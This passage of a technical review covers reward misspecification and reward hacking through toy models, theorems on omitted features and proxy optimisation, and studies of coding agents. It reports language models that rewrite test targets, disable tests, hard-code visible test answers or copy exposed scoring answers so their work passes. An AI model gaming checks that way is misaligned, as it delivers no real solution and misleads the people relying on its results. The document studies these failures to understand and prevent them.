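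With ε = 0.02 and M = 100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two states. Each cycle takes 52 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 1.90 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the proxy reward is 5 in the intermediate state, one-twentieth of the reward at the goal, and is correct everywhere else. Repeating the cycle earns 105/52, or about 2.02, per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay there, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

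A much smaller error is enough. If the intermediate state pays x, staying is better than cycling when

x > (x + 100)/52, which means x > 100/51 ≈ 1.96

In general, the threshold is εM/(1 + ε). The rarer the opportunities to reach the goal, the smaller the reward that traps the agent.

Marklund and colleagues also consider proxies that mix the true reward with the value of each state, which measures the future reward an optimal agent can expect from there. The proxy is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, up to scale and an added constant. In the example, the intermediate state has a value 95.2 above that of the common state, almost as much as the goal's 98.1, because the goal is only one step away. A mixture with β above about 0.031 therefore traps the agent. Their first theorem states that for any fixed positive minimum β, however small, the agent ends up with the worst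 possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough.

Rewards learned from people can contain this mixture without anyone intending it. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, whereas a common learning method assumes that the choice depends only on rewards received during the clips. Under a simple model of such choices, and with unlimited comparisons of single steps, Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

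The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to fit their definition of the mixture only loosely. The example also has no gap in its features. Each state has its own feature, so the designer could correct the proxy by changing one weight from 5 to −1. But designers often reward intermediate steps on purpose, to help an untrained agent that would rarely reach the goal by chance.

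Krakovna and colleagues note that such extra rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", a form that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For average reward, γ is 1. If the intermediate state has a potential of 5 and the others 0, the agent gains 5 on entering it, loses 5 on leaving and gets no extra reward for staying. The agent is still rewarded for reaching the intermediate state, but a full cycle again earns 99 and staying again earns −1 per step. This fix replaces a feature that depends only on the agent's current state with one that depends on the move between states.

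### Nine faulty rewards and sudden failures

Pan and colleagues, who distinguished the misweighting, ontological and scope errors described earlier, made one of the first systematic studies of how exploitation changes as agents become more capable. Their agents were small networks, each trained on one task in a simulator, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Besides the epidemic and the game Riverraid, the tasks were to control a few cars among human-driven ones on a highway and to give insulin to a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes.

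For each faulty proxy, the researchers trained networks of different sizes and checked whether true reward fell as the networks grew. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type of error | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | – |
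| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No | – |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | – |
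| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting in place of game score | Ontological | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

One sudden drop occurred in the traffic task when the reward used average speed. Small networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, slightly slowing the others. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose all eleven cars would travel at 25 metres per second if the car merged, but the other ten would travel at 30 if it stayed on the ramp. The average speed is then 25 with merging and 27.3 without. A stopped car counts as zero in the average however long it waits, but its commuting time keeps growing, so measuring commuting time removes the incentive to leave it there.

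In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept hospital use and the average severity of the restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues judged it politically damaging to restrict people who could see few signs of illness.

The insulin case is less clearly an exploit. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much insulin that treatment cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. This is a failure only if the patient wants the cheapest treatment, as Pan and colleagues assumed in their true reward. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network.

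The sudden drops, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, make it risky to predict a large agent's behaviour from that of a smaller one. A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent exploits either. The two correlated positively in most of the tasks, even when the agent went on to exploit the difference between them.

### Code that only has to pass the tests

Developers now often train language models to write code with a reward that depends only on whether a set of tests passes, as a stand-in for whether the model solved the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which researchers can measure the difference between passing the tests and solving the task exactly.

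The model must combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. One file contains the problem, with a blank for the answer, and a second contains the test. The reward depends on whether the test returns "true" and on a small formatting check. Because the model can rewrite both files, it can also earn the reward by changing the target or replacing the test with one that always passes. The true reward is computed from the original problem, and a run counts as reward hacking if it passes the test without solving that problem.

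Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. One of these, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated in 60.7% of its final attempts, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning with the same reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of its attempts, almost always by disabling the test.

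The missing feature here is whether the model has tampered with the files, which a program can check by comparing them with the originals. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for passing by tampering, cheating in the 7B model fell below 20% while its true performance kept improving. But this feature doesn't detect cheating that leaves the test file untouched, such as writing visible test answers directly into the code. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the model trained without the penalty did this in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before any of this training. The penalty reduced the rate to 15%, even though it did not target this exploit.

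Tests can also lead to exploits when the model isn't trained on them. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built large programs and repeatedly improved them against visible tests, each covering one function. Hidden tests then checked whether the functions worked together. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

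One repair is to add visible tests for combinations of functions, which amounts to adding features. This reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database program, but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed it on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the incentive, and can backfire when the work is beyond it.

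They call the whole gap reward hacking, although deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected. A more typical failure was a database whose functions each worked alone but not together. Khalifa and colleagues use a stricter standard on HumanEval, where a program that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones may contain an ordinary mistake. This standard seems better for studying what a gap in the features causes, since an agent can fail hidden tests through lack of skill even if its reward covers everything.

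### The same gap with different outcomes

These cases support the view that features determine which exploits are possible, but only for a given environment. The features determine which differences between policies can affect the reward, while the environment and the available actions determine which feature expectations μ(π) a policy can achieve. The lagoon exploit, for example, required targets that reappear as well as a score that did not depend on progress. In the three-state example, a reward of M/20 on the intermediate state traps the agent when ε is 0.02, but not when ε is 1/15, because the threshold for trapping it rises to M/16.

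Removing an action can close an exploit without any change to the reward. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making test files read-only so that a model can't disable the test. Finer control can instead create an exploit. When Pan and colleagues let cars in a traffic task adjust their acceleration in smaller steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

Whether an agent finds an exploit also depends on what it has already learned. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same reward and the same writable files, and cheating stayed near zero. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after imitating the unfiltered data. Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm for grasping and stacking, but it learned only to grasp. When they changed only the starting positions, so that some attempts began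 with the brick already in the gripper, some of the trained arms completed the whole task.

Instructions can also affect whether agents exploit a gap. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks, with the answers used for public scoring left in the agents' workspace. A simulated user kept asking for a higher score. The agents exploited the answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, usually by copying them or training on them. In a further experiment, adding an explicit warning against this reduced the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%, with the scoring unchanged.

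Chen and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps among stronger models in *SpecBench*. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted the use of exposed answers, whereas the gaps in *SpecBench* mostly came from programs that the weaker models could not make work.

Other studies from 2026 also disagree about how model size affects reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that hacking in its coding environment appeared only above a certain scale, where models also showed measurable signs of predicting what the evaluator would accept. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, larger models hacked less, but the largest still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better reward and clean data.

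Training may matter more than model size. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark's tasks in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* calls this comparison suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models. It recommends reporting what opportunity a model had to inspect the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

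## When does leaving out a feature make the outcome worse?

An agent that exploits a gap in its reward can still leave people better off than before. A household might gladly keep a robot that cleans every day and breaks one vase a year. Whether an omitted feature does harm depends on whether the outcome is compared with the best the agent could have achieved or with the world before the agent started. The outcome often falls short of the best, but it is worse than the starting point only under further conditions, and theorists disagree about which ones.

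### A model with a shared budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes a state s of the world as a list of L numbers, called features, each measuring something people want more of. The true reward U(s) is continuous and rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same, but it need not be a weighted sum of the features. It scores the state the agent reaches, not its whole trajectory.

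A second function, C, measures the resources each state uses, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, so increasing any feature uses more resources. Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ.

The designer gives the agent a proxy reward that depends on only J of the L features (J < L) and rises with each of those J. From a given starting state, the agent moves the world gradually through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about its route, but they assume "complete optimization", meaning that the proxy reward eventually approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows.

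Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use the sum of revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

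### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

By Theorem 1, if the agent eventually brings the world to rest at some state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the state with the highest proxy reward left community well-being above its lower bound. The agent could then lower well-being slightly, which would reduce the cost without changing the proxy reward, because the proxy reward does not depend on well-being. Since the cost changes continuously, the agent could also increase revenue slightly and remain within the budget. That would raise the proxy reward, contradicting the assumption that it was already at its maximum.

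Russell wrote that a system "often" sets the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Theorem 1 replaces "often" with "always", but it relies on a strong assumption that lowering any omitted feature frees something the agent can use elsewhere. Breaking a vase in a room that the robot never enters frees nothing, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't cover an omitted feature that helps produce the rewarded ones. For example, a robot rewarded only for clean floors has no reason to wreck its vacuum, even if the reward omits the vacuum's condition.

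Neth points out that the proof requires only that the proxy reward rise with its own features. The true reward need not rise with them, so the theorem also covers features that stand in for what the designer values. Suppose a designer cares only about cleanliness but rewards the use of bleach, and cleanliness and bleach use compete for the robot's time. Complete optimisation then drives cleanliness to its minimum, however closely it was correlated with bleach use before.

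Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state in Theorem 1 may be the best one available, so the theorem does not show that this state is bad. This happens, for example, when two goods share a budget and the proxy counts only the good that is worth twice as much per unit of that budget.

### One recommender, two starting points

Suppose every feature of the recommender has a lower bound of zero. The best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a true reward of 20. An agent that maximises the first two features ends at about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a true reward of 14.1.

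Whether this is a loss depends on the starting state. If posts first appeared in chronological order, diversity and well-being may have been high, say at (2, 2, 6, 6). That state is worth 16, so the agent makes things worse by 1.9. If the system instead started at (2, 2, 5, 5), which is worth 14, the same final state is a gain of 0.1.

The table below shows one route from (2, 2, 6, 6). The squares of these starting values add up to only 80, which leaves some spare budget. The agent uses that up first, then takes resources from diversity and well-being.

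| State | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy agrees with the true reward for more than half of the way. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the true reward is back to its starting value, and the whole net loss comes as the agent gains the last 1% of the proxy reward.

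Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this turn with sensitivity, the rate at which true reward rises with a feature divided by the rate at which cost rises with it. In the recommender, a feature with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.25 and well-being 0.083, so a unit of budget adds three times as much true reward when spent on revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and no small shift of resources helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1) revenue's sensitivity has fallen to 0.071 and well-being's has risen to 0.5, so each further shift toward revenue loses seven times as much true reward as it gains.

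The number of omitted features matters too. The true reward starts at 16. Optimizing a proxy that adds up three of the four features raises it to 17.3, while optimizing a proxy with only one of them lowers it to 10. Omitting two features also leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

### Can the loss grow without limit?

In the recommender, the lower bounds stop the fall at 14.1. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identifies when there would be no such floor. They call optimisation "u-costly" if completing it is bound to bring the true reward down to the number u or lower. For each u, consider the set of all states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u, leaving the lower bounds aside. The theorem says that these sets are compact for every u if and only if the following holds:

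For any number u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted feature, optimisation is u-costly once the lower bound of that feature is low enough.

A set of this kind is compact if it is closed and bounded. The sets in the theorem are always closed because U and C are continuous, so the condition only requires them to be bounded. This means that moving far enough in any direction from a given state must either exceed the budget or reach states worth less than u.

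To see why compactness is sufficient, consider the set of feasible states with true reward at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy reward. If an omitted feature is above its lower bound in that state, the agent can lower it and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy includes. This gives a feasible state with a higher proxy reward than any state in the set. An agent that optimises the proxy completely must eventually exceed the set's maximum proxy reward, and every state beyond that level has true reward below u. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set for some u is not compact, there is an incomplete proxy and a path of states along which the proxy reward approaches its limit while the true reward keeps returning to at least u.

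The condition fails when a trade stays worthwhile no matter how often it is repeated. With the two goods and their shared budget, one can keep giving up the cheaper good for the better one and the total keeps rising, so the set of states worth at least u is unbounded. Diminishing returns prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the sets are compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each feature, each feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows, and C always rises with each feature at no less than some positive rate.

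In the recommender example, true reward rises and then falls, but the loss is limited. Budget use depends on the square of each feature, so lowering well-being to −5 would use as much of the budget as raising it to 5. The agent would therefore stop lowering well-being at zero, even if the bounds allowed much lower values. The loss could be unlimited only if lowering a feature always freed up more of the budget.

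### Two objections to the compactness condition

Neth gives a smaller example in which leaving out a feature makes the outcome worse. People care equally about happiness x and beauty y, and the true reward is x + y. Neither feature can go below zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both features at 3.32, for a true reward of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends at (4.25, 0), where the true reward is 4.25.

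Neth's first objection is that compactness is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy does harm. The condition holds in this example, and an agent that starts from (3, 3) does lower the true reward, from 6 to 4.25. But an agent that starts from (2, 2) raises it from 4 to 4.25, because the lower bound on beauty limits how much beauty it can give up. If beauty could fall to −1, both agents would end at (4.29, −1) and lower the true reward to 3.29. With a lower bound of −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and the true reward would fall to −5.68. Theorem 2 therefore describes what would happen if some bound were low enough, without establishing that any actual bound is low enough.

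The second objection is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true reward that is bounded below. If no state is worth less than some number u, the set in the theorem contains every state with C(s) ≤ 0. That set is unbounded, since features can fall forever without exceeding the budget. Yet proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. The best state and the agent's final state are unchanged, and the start at (3, 3) is still better than the end, but the compactness condition no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty, which is another reason not to require them.

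These objections don't affect the mathematics of Theorem 2. The theorem is about unlimited losses, so it naturally excludes a true reward with a lower bound, which cannot fall without limit. But a designer usually wants to know only whether running the agent will do more harm than good. The theorem's condition can't be used to determine that, because it includes neither the starting state nor the actual lower bounds.

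### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two other conditions. Both take the lower bounds as they are.

**Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises the true reward, some omitted feature is above its lower bound.

**Actual Balance** means that some omitted feature k starts above its lower bound, and the starting state has a higher true reward than every feasible state where k is at its lower bound.

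By Theorem 1, an agent that comes to rest leaves all omitted features at their lower bounds. Under Minimal Balance, no such state has the highest true reward, so the agent misses the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, every such state is worse than the start, so the agent does harm. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, because a state with the highest true reward is at least as good as the start and so cannot have feature k at its lower bound.

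In the example of happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has some beauty. Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails for the one at (2, 2). Actual Balance therefore distinguishes these two cases, while compactness does not.

Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also require less of the true reward than Compactness does. Only limited kinds of rescaling, such as multiplying all values by a positive number, preserve Compactness. Other changes of scale can easily break it, as the function with values between 0 and 1 shows. Actual Balance requires only that states can be ordered from worse to better, and Minimal Balance only that some states are best, so people who doubt that value can be put into numbers can still accept either condition.

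Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of these people, and a fair bargain would hardly leave all the others with the minimum. Neth supports Actual Balance by arguing that the present state of the world tends to be at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that rewards the number of papers may gain from publishing a little more and caring a little less about significance. But if the papers lost all significance, no number of them would make the department better off than it is today.

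This seems plausible for a department in reasonable shape, but it has to be judged case by case. Checking Actual Balance requires knowing how good the starting state is compared with states nobody has seen, and a designer who knew that would have less need of a proxy. The condition also fails whenever the starting state is bad enough, because almost any improvement in the measured features then outweighs what the agent sacrifices.

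Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, as the recommender shows. The start at (2, 2, 6, 6) is worth 16. If only diversity or only well-being is at zero, the other three features can each reach 5.77, for a total of 17.3. Neither omitted feature therefore meets the condition, yet the agent still ends at 14.1, below the starting 16. The condition covers the loss of one feature at a time, while an agent that optimises completely minimises all the omitted features together. A weaker condition would cover this case if it required only that the start be better than every feasible state in which all omitted features are at their lower bounds. If the proxy ranks those states correctly, as it does in the recommender, this weaker condition is also necessary.

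Neth also gives two measures of the harm. The ideal proxy loss is the true reward of the best state minus that of the final state, and the actual proxy loss is the true reward of the start minus that of the final state. In the recommender, the ideal loss is 5.9 from any start. The actual loss is 1.9 from (2, 2, 6, 6) and −0.1 from (2, 2, 5, 5), a slight improvement on the start. Finding out and maximising the true reward is worthwhile if it costs less than the ideal loss, even when the proxy improves on the start.

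### Is it enough to include every feature?

A designer might respond by adding features until none is missing. The teaching risk is then zero, so if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a correct set of weights exists, but the designer still has to find it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if the designer gets the trade-offs wrong. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the true reward is a continuous function that rises with each of a finite list of features. The proxy reward is a different function that also rises with each feature. Cross and colleagues call it a tradeoff proxy, because it can differ from the true reward only in how much of one feature is worth giving up for another.

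An agent that maximises a tradeoff proxy ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no feature can rise unless another falls. This gives some protection by ruling out wasteful states. But Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible region is bounded, any point on the frontier can be the single best state under some tradeoff proxy. The worst possible outcome is therefore the frontier point with the lowest true reward. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if unlimited optimisation always brings the expected true reward down to η or lower. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some frontier point has a true reward of η or less.

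In the recommender, the worst frontier points are those with one feature at 10 and the others at zero, and they are worth 10. The following proxy includes all four features, with A for revenue, B for engagement quality, C for diversity and D for well-being:

A + 0.01 × (B² + C² + D²)

The proxy rises with each feature, but its maximum is at (10, 0, 0, 0), so an agent that maximises it ends up where it would if the proxy counted only revenue. That outcome is worse than the 14.1 that results when the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being and weights the other two features correctly.

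Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. If the ingredient budget is fixed, some proxies that rise with both features are highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

In a total catastrophe, the agent brings about the worst feasible state. Cross and colleagues prove that some pair of true reward and tradeoff proxy leads to one if and only if the feasible region contains a state such that every other feasible state is higher than it in some feature and lower in another. A rhombus with corners at (0, 4), (3, 3), (4, 0) and (1, 1) has two such states, (0, 4) and (4, 0). If the true reward is x + 4y and the proxy is 4x + y, the agent goes to (4, 0), where the proxy reward is 16 and the true reward is 4, the lowest in the region.

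The recommender has no such state, because (0, 0, 0, 0) is feasible and lies below everything else. Cross and colleagues regard regions like the rhombus as possible but not very natural, and they say the same of regions where no tradeoff proxy does harm. An example of the second kind is a region where each feature has its own separate limit, so all of them can be at their highest together.

Testing a proxy on most states does not rule out a catastrophe either. Cross and colleagues also consider a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. A proxy that is correct for the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1 makes the crash the agent's first choice. For continuous worlds, they prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however small the permitted error and however rarely the proxy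 may exceed it. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the proxy at the worst state. They describe this construction as unnatural and stress that their theorems establish only that catastrophic proxies exist. The model does not include which proxies training tends to produce, so it cannot show how likely a catastrophic one is.

### How much depends on unlimited optimisation

All of these theorems describe what happens in the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume complete optimisation, Neth's balance conditions depend on Theorem 1, which makes the same assumption, and Cross and colleagues let the agent's optimising power grow to infinity. None of the results shows how quickly the outcome gets worse. They also assume that the proxy stays the same and that the agent may change any feature, so they don't cover a designer who changes the proxy over time or an agent that holds the omitted features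 fixed.

The railway junction shows how much the limit matters. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues describe picks each setting with a probability proportional to e^(kg), where g is its proxy value and k is the optimising power. With k at 0, all four settings are equally likely, so the crash has a probability of 25%. With the same flawed proxy, that probability rises to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50.

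Stopping early is not safe in itself, however. In the recommender, the states (5, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 0, 0) both have a proxy reward of 10, but the first is worth 20 and the second 10. Under the model, the agent can pass through either state. The earlier table shows gains only because the agent on the route it describes never gives up diversity or well-being without getting something in return.

Measurements on language models show a similar rise and fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, build on experiments by Gao and colleagues, who trained models against a learned reward and measured how far their outputs moved from those of the original model. True reward at first grew with the square root of this distance, K, and beyond some point it stalled or fell. Aouad and colleagues ask how that point depends on M, the number of human comparisons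 behind the learned reward. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible responses, and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. If p is one in a thousand and M is 300,000, the gain is at most 3.6σ, and doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit to only 3.8σ. The experiments used a large reward model in place of human judges, and a curve of this form fitted the results closely. The errors here come from limited data, not from a known omitted feature, so the experiments support the general pattern seen in the recommender more than its particular cause.

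In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) centre their argument on the agent's capability. Their baseline is the best result a policy can achieve with no information about its environment or the true reward. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. They prove that an agent that fully optimises a fixed proxy can stay above a safety threshold only if the proxy contains a certain amount of information about the true reward. That amount grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable. For software that runs an energy grid, they suggest it could reach millions or billions of terabytes. This is a rough illustration, and the theorem behind it assumes that the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the value of the others,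 although people's values are surely more regular than that.

In the same model, an imperfect proxy can still be worth using. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can convey, optimising some proxy to some limited degree beats the baseline on average, as long as the policies that look equally good beforehand do not all turn out equally good. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a suitable degree of optimisation exists but does not provide a way to find it.

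An agent may also be driven only partly by its proxy. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several features, with diminishing returns on each. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and the designer's real aims drive the rest. A feature with true weight w and reward weight r has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation includes it, and only (1 − λ)w if not. Wang and Huang prove that every omitted feature receives less effort than it would in the best allocation, provided every feature gets some effort in both allocations. They present this as a case of Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result in economics about workers who neglect tasks their employer finds hard to measure.

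From this, Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable under any evaluation that leaves something out. But they compare the agent's allocation with the best one, and an agent can fall short of that and still be useful. The recommender fits their model if the agent has 100 units of effort and each feature equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With all weights equal to 1 and λ at 0.5, the agent ends at (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16). This is worth 19.0, less than the best possible 20 but well above the starting value of 16 at (2, 2, 6, 6). The agent ends up worse than it started only if λ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Wang and Huang add that the neglect is milder when effort on an evaluated feature also improves an omitted one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

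## Can an agent with an incomplete reward be kept from exploiting the gaps?

A designer who cannot write down the true reward may use a proxy instead. The proxy is safe to optimise if increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that no useful proxy is safe in this sense unless something restricts the agent's behaviour. Researchers have proposed several restrictions, but most require information that the designer already lacked.

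### Why no useful proxy is safe for every policy

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when the true reward does not, or the reverse, but it never ranks them in the opposite order.

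In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Roughly, a designer can leave features out if together they matter no more than each feature that stays in.

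This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy for the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic every day earns 1 a day. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten earns 0.9 a day on average. The owner values the first at 1 and the second at 1.9, so the proxy and the owner's reward rank the two robots in opposite orders.

The same thing happens in every finite decision process. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, so each reward defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two rewards after removing the part of each that contributes equally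 to every policy's return and scaling what remains to length 1. If r₁ and r₂ differ, a small step in the direction r₁ − r₂ raises the first return and lowers the second, each in proportion to 1 − r₁ · r₂. A policy that gives every action some probability can always be adjusted slightly in this direction, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Considering only policies with close to the best return, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because each set still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

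Finite sets of policies are different because they may contain no policy a small step away from a given one. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit frequencies, some useful proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies identically. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the ranking of some policies. Just before the first reversal, the reward must reach a point where two policies tie, and the reward at that point is the proxy.

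They also define a stricter relation, called simplification, for proxies that only remove distinctions. A simplification may turn a preference into a tie, but it must keep every existing tie. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is a simplification. The proxy for the attic and bedroom is not, because the owner in that example doesn't mind whether the robot cleans the attic or the kitchen, but the proxy gives a higher reward for the attic. A simplification always exists for a finite set in which no two policies tie, but there may be few options. A world with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and for each ranking that a reward can produce, a simplification can create a tie in only one of the six pairs of policies.

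Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a strict standard. A reward is hackable if it reverses the true ranking of even one pair of policies, including pairs that are almost equally good or that no training process would ever find. For example, a dishwashing robot has a hackable reward if some policy solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, although the robot's failure to choose that policy is no cause for worry. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on the reward alone, but it doesn't show that an agent will hack its reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit the available policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that don't maximise a reward.

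### Freezing the omitted features or changing the list

One way to limit the agent's policies is to forbid it to change anything its reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in their model, where a recommender system divides a budget among revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. The designer builds the proxy by taking the true reward and fixing the omitted features at their starting values. As long as the agent leaves those features alone, the proxy equals the true reward, so any change that raises the proxy also raises the true reward. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), an agent that raises only revenue and engagement quality stops at (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6). Its true reward there is 19.5, compared with 14.1 for an unrestricted agent.

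Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy lets the agent change the omitted features, but the designer replaces the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't work without a further assumption, because the agent might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the designer can react. The only way to guarantee against a loss would then be to switch the agent off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted feature only as far as it must to raise the proxy.

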